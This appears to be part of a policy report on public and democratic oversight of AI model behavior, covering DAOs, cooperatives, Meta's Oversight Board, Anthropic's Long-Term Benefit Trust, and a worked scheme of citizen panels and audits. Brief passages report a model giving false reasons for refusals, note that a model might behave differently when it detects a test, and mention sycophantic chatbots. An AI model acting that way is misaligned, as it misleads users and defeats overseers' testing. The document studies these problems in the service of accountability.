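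Choosing training data involves judgments about values, so many people's views could help. But nobody could usefully review the enormous datasets used in the first stage of training, and a community would have more influence over the smaller sets that companies use later to shape behavior. Public input is also suited to questions about a model's values and biases, but not to technical design choices such as the number of layers. Members might help decide which dangers to test for and how well a model must do before release, though they would need technical advice.

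These distinctions are sensible, and the decisions they favor are much the same as those made in a behavior document. But existing networks hold votes on their technical settings, not on how a model behaves. Holders of Bittensor's tokens vote on how to run the parts of its training network and how to distribute rewards among them. Giza and Modulus Labs were exploring DAOs to decide the technical settings of networks that prove a model's answers came from the stated program.

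Since no contract can retrain a model, Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed to prove they had trained a model as the members decided. Nobody can yet produce such proof for the most advanced models. A blockchain could keep a permanent public record of each decision, but the survey acknowledges that DAOs' voting methods don't need one, and an AI company could publish its decisions on an ordinary website.

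Weighting votes by tokens seems especially hard to justify for an AI model. A Compound voter with more COMP has more money at risk in Compound, which gives some reason to count that vote more heavily. But people's exposure to an AI model's advice on medicine or politics doesn't rise in proportion to the tokens they hold, and a government or advertiser that wanted to change the advice could buy the votes.

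Allen and colleagues also mention that separate communities could adapt the same open model and each govern its own version. This would lower the stakes of any one vote, since people who lost could move to another version or make their own. But it would not settle who belongs to each community.

### One member, one vote

A cooperative answers that question by enrolling members. A credit union, for example, belongs to its depositors, who each get one vote for the board whether they have $100 or $100,000 in savings. If the 10,000 holders in the earlier example had formed a cooperative, the five richest would have had five votes between them, not 60,000. Nobody could have gained control by buying shares, though a campaign could still have recruited new members, as happened in ICANN's election.

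Cooperatives have another advantage over most of the schemes described so far. Their members own the operator, so they can replace the management instead of relying on its promise to respect a vote. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) places this kind of arrangement in a wider family in which the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. By contrast, owners set the rules in a company, and a government sets them under regulation.

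This governance model has reached AI mainly through data. Garrido-Merchán describes data cooperatives, modeled on credit unions, whose members pool their personal data and decide together how others may use it. A cooperative could negotiate the terms on which an AI company trains on its members' data, but the members would have no vote on the finished AI model unless the agreement gave them one.

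Owning the model itself would cost far more. Only a handful of companies and governments have the computers to train the most advanced models. BigScience, a large research collaboration, built an openly licensed language model on publicly funded supercomputers, so a group without a corporate owner can build a model with enough outside help. A cooperative that wanted to keep up with the leading companies would need that help again for every new model. Private investors could provide it, but they usually expect votes in proportion to their money.

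## Checking which lessons carry over to AI models

No cooperative owns a leading AI model, so for now only the law or a company's own consent can limit how it runs its model. In July 2026 Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos of the Oversight Board argued in Tech Policy Press that AI companies should accept much the same limits as Meta has. They were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who a month earlier had called for new laws and, because laws come slowly, for companies to restrain themselves as well.

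### The argument for transfer

Yoshino and Lemos rely on three premises:

1. A private company holds great power over the public.
2. Such power needs independent overseers, standards that the company can't change whenever it likes, and published reasons for decisions.
3. These needs come from the power itself and don't depend on the technology.

If all of this is true, AI companies need outside oversight at least as much as Meta does. But appointed experts could provide that oversight without giving users a vote, so the case for user democracy needs a further premise. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Position*, arguing that everyone AI affects has a right to help set its goals and limits, much as residents should help shape their city, partly because the public produced the data that companies train on.

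Few people dispute that AI companies have great power. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in August, Kevin Frazier told Yoshino that AI affects the economy, culture and politics as well as speech. But users can escape some of this power more easily than they could escape Facebook's. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can quickly switch to Claude without losing touch with friends. Competition should therefore restrain AI companies on matters their users notice, but it does much less to correct hidden faults or protect people who never chose the product.

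Frazier mainly doubted whether any overseers could know enough. He said that judging a hateful post is often easy, but asked listeners to imagine a company deciding whether to release an agent that would replace 10,000 workers in three days. Yoshino did not answer this directly. One possible reply is that the question is only partly technical. Economists can estimate how many people would lose their jobs, but their training doesn't settle whether the benefits justify the job losses.

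Anthropic's history supports the demand for outside standards. The company's 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the UN's human rights declaration and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* essay. The 2026 version no longer refers to the declaration, a change Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make. A University of Oxford (2026) commentary calls this regrettable because the new text does not clearly include rights such as liberty and freedom of religion. Yoshino and Lemos would accept standards that a company writes itself only if it commits to them in advance.

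International human rights law is harder to rewrite, and Yoshino prefers it to ethics, which he finds too subjective when a small group inside a company decides what is ethical. Human rights law can help with discrimination or political censorship, but it offers little guidance on much of what a behavior document covers, such as how bluntly a model should criticize a user's business plan.

Suzanne Nossel's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* makes the strongest case for published reasons and a right of appeal. Nossel, who sits on the Oversight Board, objects that Anthropic gave the model directions but made no promises to users. If Claude refuses to answer a political question, the user has no right to an explanation and nobody to appeal to. She slightly overstates her case in saying the document contains no safeguards for users, since Anthropic instructs Claude to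 tell them what it can't help with, even when a business customer would prefer that it didn't. But users have no remedy if Claude fails to follow that instruction.

Nossel suggests that models could show users the reasoning behind a refusal. The Oversight Board's later tests cast doubt on this, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave a false reason for refusing. A trustworthy explanation would have to come from someone who can compare many answers, inside or outside the company.

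The premise that technology makes no difference is the weakest of the three. Kate Klonick pointed out on the podcast that the Board protects users' rights, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, is meant to protect humanity's safety. Yoshino replied that rights and structures depend on each other, so AI needs both kinds of body. Klonick then said her question was about enforcement. Technology matters a great deal there, because an overseer can check whether Meta removed a post much more easily than whether a model's behavior has changed.

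The reasons for overseeing a powerful company may therefore carry over to AI even where the methods do not. The table compares the precedents with AI models on eight features.

| How AI models differ | Precedent | Does its lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are private and vary each time | Oversight Board rulings on single posts | Weakens, though policy advice still works |
| Training may not produce what the text describes | LambdaMOO ballots that wizards turned into commands | Fails without independent tests |
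| Most users supply money and data, not labor | Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia | Fails for most users |
| Users seldom form a community | Wikipedia's consensus | Fails, though random samples still work |
| Harms reach people who don't use the model | Facebook's votes, open only to users | Weakens |
| Some questions need expertise or secrecy | Old School RuneScape's list of unpolled subjects | Survives |
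| Individuals can change their own settings | LambdaMOO's command for hiding a player's words | Survives |
| Anyone can copy open weights | The Spanish Wikipedia fork | Survives for open models only |

### Private answers

When the Oversight Board orders Meta to take down a post, anyone can check that the post is gone. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) notes that moderation mostly concerns what users may post, while disputes about AI concern what the company's own product tells people. It mentions a Minnesota solar contractor who sued over an AI product's false reports that the business had been accused of deceptive sales practices. Had the claim been a Facebook post, the contractor could have asked Meta to delete it. An AI model can repeat the claim in new words to the next person who asks, and the contractor may never find out.

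Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to an answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They also want companies to stop models from regenerating material that has been removed for good reason. A complaints desk can reply to users, but preventing regeneration requires a change to the model or its filters.

An overseer could use complaints to find problems, but a binding order to correct one conversation would achieve very little. At Meta, the Board's recommendations mattered more than its rulings, and this difference would probably be greater at an AI company. The Board's tests of AI models are therefore a better guide to overseeing AI than its procedure for single posts.

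The law also gives AI companies a reason to keep control. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree Section 230, the liability shield for platforms, will not protect AI models in the same way. A company that might have to pay damages for a model's answers can argue for overriding its users much as LambdaMOO's wizards did, and its argument is stronger than Facebook's was.

### The gap between a written rule and a trained model

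LambdaMOO's users could check a command they had voted for by trying it. Suppose ChatGPT's users voted that the model must present the best arguments on both sides whenever someone asks about abortion. OpenAI could add that rule to its Model Spec the same day. But a voter who then asked about abortion and got a balanced answer would learn almost nothing about the answers other people were getting.

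Allen and colleagues describe any automated decision as a chain in which a person intends something, someone turns that intention into a program, and the program turns inputs into outputs. This helps to separate the things that could go wrong. If a self-driving car is meant to stop at stop signs, for example, the program might not reflect that intention, the company might secretly run a different program, or someone might tamper with the result.

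Special hardware or cryptography can produce a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. For the abortion rule, this could show that OpenAI was using the model it said it had trained, but not that the training had worked, because a biased model would get an equally valid certificate.

Vague rules make this harder to check. In *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a group of about 15 AI safety workers and research fellows noted that much of Anthropic's text is deliberately hedged, so a lot depends on how the company trains the model to follow it. They asked for at least a short public overview of that process, like the one Anthropic gave in 2023. Nossel could not tell whether the constitution was part of Claude's training or a set of rules added on top. When she asked Claude about the document a week after its release, Claude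 had no information about it until it ran a search. This is weak evidence, since a model can learn habits from a text without being able to name it, or recite a text without following it.

Testing is more informative than asking. If a model breaks a rule in a share *p* of relevant conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests will all miss the problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, voters could be 95 percent confident that the model breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 conversations. If 10 million people asked about abortion in a year, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 biased answers. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real conversations and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

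Platforms don't enforce their rules perfectly either. Meta's moderators missed the Polish post about curtains, and Wikipedia's editors often can't prove that someone used a chatbot. But other people can see a bad post and report it. Only the company can see the overall pattern in people's private conversations with a model. A "binding" vote on the model's behavior would therefore mean little unless someone independent could test the model and publish the results.

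### What users can withhold

Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors have influence because they can stop working. Most people who use an AI model do no work that the company would miss. They are more like Old School RuneScape's players, who can stop paying, but even that comparison overstates their influence. Frazier said on the podcast that only 3.3 percent of Americans pay for an AI subscription.

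Users also supply data, which Mushkani and colleagues think communities should own and manage collectively. They suggest local data trusts, which could bargain on behalf of many people. An individual has almost no leverage, because opting out of training affects only future models and a company will hardly notice losing one person's chats among millions.

Large customers have much more leverage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic's October stock market filing includes case-study images for Walmart, Verizon and SAP. If Walmart threatened to leave over how Claude handled customer complaints, Anthropic would have a strong reason to listen. But Walmart would be representing its own interests, which may differ from those of the shoppers who were complaining.

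Employees come closest to having the power Reddit's moderators once had. Klonick recalled that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the staff revolted and he returned. The company could not easily replace the people who built its models. Employees can use this leverage for or against the public interest, and users have no say in which.

Most users also have little in common with each other. Anthropic's survey of Claude users reached people in 159 countries, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). They included a lawyer in India who had begun reading *Hamlet* and a software engineer in Germany who had finally built a modification for World of Warcraft. These two probably never see each other's conversations, and they don't share a project like writing an encyclopedia. If they disagreed about how Claude should behave, someone judging the discussion as a Wikipedia closer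 does would have no common aim to weigh their arguments against.

Consensus might still work in a smaller group, such as doctors at one hospital who use the same model for the same tasks. For larger groups, a company would do better with a random sample of all users, because the people in it don't need to know each other beforehand. An election would work less well because few voters would know the candidates, and any organized group could vote as a bloc, as Goonswarm did in EVE Online.

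### People outside the vote

Many employers use AI to screen job applicants. Yoshino gave the example of a video interview system that marks people down for making too little eye contact, which could disadvantage some disabled applicants. The employer is the software company's customer, so if the company let its customers vote on the rules, applicants would have no vote. Employers might reasonably prefer a fast system to a fair one.

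Existing law may protect some of these people. In the United States, applicants can challenge a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Yoshino is watching *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, to see how well this principle works for AI. If it works, the applicants may not need a vote on this question. He is less confident about privacy, where lawmakers writing older laws did not anticipate how easily AI can assemble a profile from scattered data.

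Facebook had the same problem, since the Rohingya who suffered violence in Myanmar could be harmed by users' posts even if they did not use Facebook themselves. A vote of all users would have given them little protection. The Oversight Board's approach carries over better, because human rights standards protect people whether or not they are customers. A sample drawn from the whole population rather than a list of users would also include some of those affected.

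The limits of that population are hard to define. Frazier worries about communities that have barely started to use AI but whose young people will make up much of its future public. Mushkani and colleagues argue that everyone affected should have a say, which for a widely used model could mean most of the world. Somebody would have to divide up the seats, and ICANN's election showed how unequal votes can become when every region gets one seat.

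Some decisions also depend on information that a company shouldn't publish. Suppose tests found that a model gave useful help with one step in making a virus more dangerous. An overseer that published the test questions and answers to explain its decision would spread the method. It could still announce that the model had failed, what the company had to fix, and by when. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee worked from a partly redacted file in the Fram case.

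Even on dangerous subjects, the public can decide some things. Stricter rules about biology will stop more harmful answers but also block more students with innocent questions. Scientists can estimate how many of each to expect, and the public can choose the balance it prefers. A published list of subjects closed to a vote, like Old School RuneScape's, would also help. But outsiders would find it harder at an AI company than at a game company to judge whether something had to stay secret or was only embarrassing.

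### Settings and copies

LambdaMOO's command for hiding another player's words would have kept Mr. Bungle's victims from reading the abuse, but everybody else in the room could still have seen it. Personal settings have the same limit in AI. Users who want answers of different lengths can each choose their own without a vote, but no personal setting can resolve whether a model should help a stranger write a false accusation about you.

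Flattery is a harder case, even though a user who chooses a chatbot that agrees with everything they say may seem to affect no one else. Carozza and Nossel mention criticism of Altman for taking too relaxed a view of sycophantic chatbots and mental health, and a person in a crisis may be most drawn to constant agreement. People can disagree about whether a company should offer that choice at all. They can also disagree about what the default should be, as German Wikipedia's editors did over Media Viewer, even though each reader could have turned it off.

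Open weights give users a stronger form of exit than a Wikipedia fork does. A fork needs contributors as well as text, but a group that downloads an open model has a working copy at once and can train it to follow different rules. The group still needs money and computers to keep improving the model, or better ones will soon overtake it. Claude's users can't do this because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

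The ability to copy a model also makes safety rules easier to evade. If users voted to ban some kind of dangerous help, people who wanted that help could switch to an open model without the ban. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says open Chinese models will probably tell people whatever they want, and asks whether competition from them will make Anthropic and OpenAI rethink their restrictions. Wikipedia's contributors had influence because they could threaten to fork the site, but with AI, fear of losing users could lead a company to drop a rule that most of the public supports.

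### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The nearest existing arrangement at a leading AI company is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The Trust is supposed to keep them to that purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "purpose trust" with five voting trustees, set up under Delaware law to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026).

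The Trust's main power is to elect directors through a special class of stock. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out the seven seats on the board as they stood on October 7, before the company's planned sale of shares to the public:

| Who elects them | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
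| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

This formally gave the Trust's directors a majority, but one seat had been empty since May, so they had three votes out of six. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so his side would have won if the board had split between the Trust's directors and the others.

The Trust also gets advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions. Based on loops's account, the Trust would probably do this through the directors it elects, which is another reason to fill an empty seat quickly.

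Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but complain that it works in near-total secrecy. Its governing agreement was not public in July. They also criticize the trustees' one-year terms, which Frazier thinks encourage short-term thinking. The other trustees decide whether a trustee stays, so one who often disagrees with them has a reason to keep quiet. Short terms might help if outsiders chose the trustees instead and could replace bad ones.

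Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about secrecy. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Rijo lists trust and founder agreements among the filing's 33 exhibits. The company's Public Benefit Report also ends with a commentary from the Trust. These are improvements, but the published agreement shows only what the trustees may do. Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to publish their decisions with reasons, as the Oversight Board does.

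Critics have also asked who can overrule the Trust. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, the arrangement is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. The planned share sale would give Anthropic's seven co-founders more power. They would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Trust would still elect most of the board.

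Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would gain control once enough founders had left. If that is right, the Trust protects better against future managers than against the people who run Anthropic today. This may be deliberate, since the founders presumably trust themselves more than their successors, but it is less reassuring for someone who worries about the founders' judgment.

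Klonick doubts that the Trust is much better than an ordinary board. OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove its chief executive, but the employees' revolt reversed the decision. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem even if nobody formally overruled them. Sarah Kreps thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Other experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit.

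Claude users don't share in the Trust's powers. They can't vote for a trustee, ask the Trust to review a refusal, or petition it to change the constitution, whereas Facebook users can at least appeal to the Oversight Board.

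## Designing a scheme for an AI company, a worked example

Suppose an AI company has 1.2 billion weekly users, the number in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and wants the public to control how its model handles political persuasion. Its staff would still control the rest of the behavior document. No company has run such a scheme, so a designer can copy some parts from arrangements that worked elsewhere but has to infer the rest.

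### The question

Political persuasion is a good subject for a first attempt because people disagree about it. In its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to each prompt and had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings matched about 80 percent of the time. The differences clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

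OpenAI also acknowledged a limitation of the survey, which was that participants judged answers to particular prompts and didn't have to consider what might happen if a model tailored political messages to millions of voters. Writing a persuasive speech for one student does little harm, but offering the same service at that scale could affect an election. The public should therefore hear about a policy's wider effects and then vote on the policy, not just on sample answers.

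"How should the model handle political persuasion?" is too broad for a ballot. People may want the model to write a campaign speech on request but not to volunteer its own opinions or send messages to thousands of voters for a campaign. Voters should decide these points separately, as Old School RuneScape's players do. One of the clauses might read:

*The model may write political arguments for anyone who asks. It must not use what it remembers about a person to choose political arguments for that person, unless the person asks it to.*

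The ballot should include examples, as the Model Spec does. The model would comply if it used a remembered home state to list the right Senate candidates, but not if it used a remembered fear of losing a job to pick an argument against immigration. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs, so the drafters would have few guides to follow.

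The ballot also has to fix the clause's rank, since users or businesses can override the lower-ranking rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's October revision moved a principle about controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. A company could weaken a clause approved by vote in the same way, without changing its wording. This clause should rank above anything a business customer can change, because otherwise a political campaign that was a customer could turn it off.

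### The electorate

The product may help elect a government that also rules people who have never used it. The company's 1.2 billion users are about 15 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Aviv Ovadya suggests in a Belfer Center paper that a platform could also invite non-users whom a policy affects.

The company could draw two equal groups, one from its account list and one from the general adult population, and adopt a clause only if it wins in both. This proposal is an inference, since none of the platforms has tried it. Finding people outside the account list would be expensive, and taking part might be dangerous for them in some countries. Ovadya recommends starting in one country that the company knows well and that has a single dominant language, which would be sensible here too.

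Frazier prefers elected delegates. In his plan for Meta, users would join "federations" based on their views about privacy or moderation, and each federation would have votes in proportion to its membership. This would spare most users from studying the rules, but it would leave out non-users and reward whoever recruits the most members. For rules about political persuasion, the political parties would probably recruit the most. Frazier concedes that citizens' assemblies may be part of a better design.

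### What an open vote would produce

The simplest procedure is to let all users vote. With the turnouts Facebook achieved, the numbers would be:

| Turnout | Votes cast | A 30 percent quorum is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06%, as in December 2012 | 720,000 | 500 times |
| 0.3%, as in April 2009 | 3.6 million | 100 times |
| 30% | 360 million | (quorum met) |

The quorum of 360 million is more people than live in the United States. A company could choose a lower one, but as at Facebook, opponents could sometimes defeat a proposal by not voting. With a quorum of 1 percent, or 12 million, a proposal with 11 million yes votes and 2 million no votes would pass, but it would fail if the opponents didn't vote.

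Counting only supporting votes toward the minimum solves this problem. The company could require yes votes from 0.5 percent of users, or 6 million people, and more yes votes than no votes. The 11 million supporters would then win whether or not the opponents took part, so opponents would have no reason to abstain.

But this rule doesn't increase turnout. With Facebook's 2009 turnout and 74 percent support, a proposal would get about 2.7 million yes votes, less than half of what it needed. At the December 2012 turnout, 88 percent support would come to only 634,000. The company could lower the requirement to 2.6 million, but then a group smaller than a large political party, about one user in 460, could set a rule for everyone else.

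### A panel and a follow-up vote

A better procedure would have a small random panel write the clause and a larger random group vote on it:

1. The company pays an independent organizer a fixed sum to run the process.
2. The organizer draws 200 people, half from each group, and pays them to meet for three weekends. They question campaigners, election officials, researchers and the company's engineers, and they can rewrite the draft.
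3. If at least 70 percent of the panel supports a text, it goes to a follow-up vote.
4. The organizer recruits 10,000 new people, 5,000 from each group. They get a one-page argument from each side and have a week to vote.
5. The clause is binding if at least 55 percent of voters in each group approve it. If it wins a majority in both groups but falls short of 55 percent in either, the company may refuse it but must publish its reasons.

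The follow-up vote matters because people who have studied a question for three weekends may no longer think like those who haven't. It also measures opinion more precisely, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points for each group of 5,000, compared with about 7 points for a panel of 200.

Random selection also makes organized voting much less effective. Suppose a campaign controls 400,000 accounts. If 3.6 million other people voted in an open ballot and split evenly, the campaign's votes would give its side 55 percent. Now suppose the organizer invites 20,000 account holders, chosen at random from 1.2 billion users, and a quarter of them accept. The campaign could expect about seven invitations, so even if it accepted them all, it would have about 0.1 percent of the 5,000 votes. The organizer would also have to check the identities of only the people it invited.

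If the company paid panelists $200 a day for six days and voters $20 each, the payments would total $440,000. Translators, experts and the organizer's staff would probably bring the cost to several million dollars. Ovadya estimates that a single assembly could finish within three months, and the follow-up vote would add a few weeks.

Evidence from citizens' assemblies and Meta's forums supports random selection and paid study, but the 70 and 55 percent thresholds and the size of each group are judgments. Refusals could still skew the result, so the organizer should publish how many people in each group accepted the invitation.

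### Response and proof

The company should have 60 days to respond, as Meta does for the Oversight Board's recommendations. It would have to adopt a binding clause word for word unless the law forbade it or an independent tester confirmed that the company could not train a model to follow it. If either exception applied, the company would return the clause to the panel with an explanation. OpenAI skipped this kind of check in 2025 when it turned people's rankings into proposed changes without asking them whether the final wording matched what they meant.

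The company would then have, say, 90 days to train and release a model that followed the clause. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals show that a company can test a model against its document, but outsiders should test it too. *SpecEval* (2025) offers one method, in which AI models judge how well other models follow their developers' published guidelines.

The clause about memory would need a test on real accounts, like the one in CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the US midterm elections. Each asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side).

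Comparing answers with memory on and off shows what memory changes, which is what the clause is meant to limit. An auditor could run the test before and after the company trained its model on the clause. A worldwide audit would need many more people, and humans should check some of its ratings, especially if the company under test made one of the judges.

Users could also report answers that break the clause, and the auditor could use these reports to choose what to test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* mentions user reporting as a benefit of published documents.

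The panel should set a pass mark before anyone sees the results. If 1 percent of users had one political conversation a week, a model that broke the clause once in 1,000 of those conversations would do so 12,000 times a week. People may reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable, but if the company decides afterward, it can call almost any result a success.

Penalties could start small and grow. The company might have to publish a plan to fix the problem after one failed test, pay a fine after a second, and switch off memory in political conversations after a third. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics, found that many communities that had long managed fisheries, forests or irrigation well had graduated penalties and monitors who answered to the users. Garrido-Merchán applies her principles to AI, but it is an inference that they would work for a company with a billion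 users.

### Why a promise needs a lock

The company may be tempted to break its promise after a vote it dislikes. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect the company to keep it even when the company would benefit from breaking it.

Gowder, in *The Networked Leviathan* (2023), explains the idea with an imaginary dictator, Caligula, who spends $1,000 each time she punishes a tax evader. People who own less than $1,000 know she would lose money by punishing them, so they don't pay. But Caligula could profit by falsely accusing rich people and taking everything they own, so they hide their money or leave the country, and she has less to tax.

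Now suppose Caligula builds a machine she can't turn off, which punishes every evader and nobody else. Poor people pay because the threat is real, and rich people invest because their property is safe. Since everyone pays, the machine never has to punish anyone. This works only if the machine binds Caligula and her citizens know that it does.

The same reasoning applies to the AI company. Suppose breaking the clause would earn it $50 million in an election year, from campaigns that want tailored messages. If *G* is this gain, *D* the penalty for breaking the promise and *p* the chance that somebody enforces the penalty, a company that cares only about money will keep its promise when

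*p* × *D* > *G*

Suppose the company would gain $50 million by breaking its promise. A penalty of $100 million with a one in ten chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company would break it. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million at the same chance of enforcement, or the chance of enforcement would have to exceed one in two at the same penalty.

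In a later chapter, *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, Gowder applies this test to the Oversight Board and doubts that courts or the public could punish Meta enough to deter it from disobeying the Board. He also argues that transparency achieves little if users who learn of a broken promise can't act together to punish the company. One remedy he suggests is to let organized outside groups sue for damages.

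A credible commitment can also protect the company. Gowder cites Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack. It dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and a conspiracy forum in 2019. By Cloudflare's account, the number of authoritarian governments pressing it to drop human rights organizations then rose sharply, and they often quoted its own reasoning. Cloudflare later changed its policy to give up this discretion. A ruling party that wants friendlier answers from a chatbot likewise has less reason to threaten a company that can't change the clause on its own.

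Gowder, who once advised Facebook on the design of the Oversight Board, limits his argument to harms that companies themselves want to avoid, such as helping to incite a genocide. A company that makes money from political persuasion may have less interest in restraint, and if it can choose its own constraints, it will probably choose weak ones.

### Ranking the locks

The devices below are ranked from easiest to hardest to undo. This order is an inference from how such arrangements usually work, and the exact legal terms could change it.

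| Device | How the company could escape it | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Blog promise | Publish a different promise | Bad publicity if it breaks its word |
| Contract term | Change its terms of service, or pay damages if the contract is with an outside organizer | Legal risk |
| Board seats for outsiders | Persuade shareholders to abolish the seats | Less control over all its decisions |
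| Charter with an amendment lock | Persuade whoever holds the lock to agree | Slower changes and possibly warier investors |
| Irrevocable trust | Stop paying in and wait for the money to run out | Cash in advance |
| Statute | Lobby for repeal or challenge the law in court | Compliance costs and less flexibility |

A mechanism that is hard to undo may still cover very little. A trust protects money but can't make the company train a model. Directors can block a decision, but they also owe duties to shareholders and may know little about political persuasion.

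Existing regulation falls far short of this scheme. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to describe how their models should behave. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, they must list the model's principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. GovAI argues that the purpose is to help regulators assess safety measures, and the code gives the public no vote. A statute could make a company's promise to obey its panel enforceable. In the United States, though, a law that directly dictated a model's political answers could face a First Amendment challenge.

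The company could combine three of the devices. Its contract with the organizer could set damages if the company ignores a binding result. It could put $25 million in an irrevocable trust, enough for five years of panels and tests at an assumed $5 million a year. Its charter could require the trustees' consent to any change in the scheme.

Gowder points out that independent enforcers create a further problem, because the company must also commit to leaving them independent. He suggests giving an enforcer direct control through software, with audits to check for back doors. At an AI company, the auditor could hold a digital key required for a new model to use memory in political conversations. This would be a strong safeguard, but it could delay releases, and nobody has tried it.

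### Changing the rules, and emergencies

The procedure should be harder to change than the clause. The panel could revise the clause every year through the usual process, but changing who votes, what they vote on, the thresholds or the choice of auditor would require the company, the trustees and a fresh random sample to agree. The scheme should continue unless a follow-up vote ends it, because an expiry date would let the company get rid of it by waiting.

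A lock becomes dangerous when the company has to correct a safety fault quickly. Suppose three weeks before an election, people find they can get the model to write convincing fake messages from election officials with the wrong voting date. They argue that the clause allows this because it lets the model write political arguments for anyone who asks. The company should fix the problem within hours, but the panel would need months.

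The company should therefore be able to make the model more restrictive at once, provided it publishes the change within a day. The change would lapse after 14 days unless an independent reviewer extended it. But the company could use this power to block legitimate political help during the last two weeks of a campaign, so the reviewer would need the authority to cancel the restriction within 48 hours. The company should always be free to shut down a dangerous model. These time limits are inference, but Beanstalk's losses are good evidence that an emergency procedure needs tight limits.

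### Warning signs

Someone judging a real scheme can check for most of these problems before the first vote.

| Warning sign | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The quorum is far above any turnout the company has achieved | Every vote is advisory | Evidence: Facebook |
| The company alone writes the options | Voters can't choose what they want | Evidence: Facebook's June 2012 vote |
| The company can lower a rule's rank without a vote | The wording stays but businesses or users can override it | Inference from OpenAI's October 2026 revision |
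| Only customers can vote on a rule that affects everyone | The rule favors customers | Inference |
| No outsider can test the finished product | Nobody can tell whether the vote changed anything | Inference from OpenAI's admission that its models don't fully match the Spec |
| The company can change or end the scheme alone | It does so when the scheme becomes inconvenient | Evidence: LambdaMOO, Facebook and ICANN |
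| The overseers depend on new payments from the company | The company can shrink them without breaking a promise | Evidence: Meta's Oversight Board |
| Emergency powers have no time limit | Temporary exceptions become permanent | Inference |
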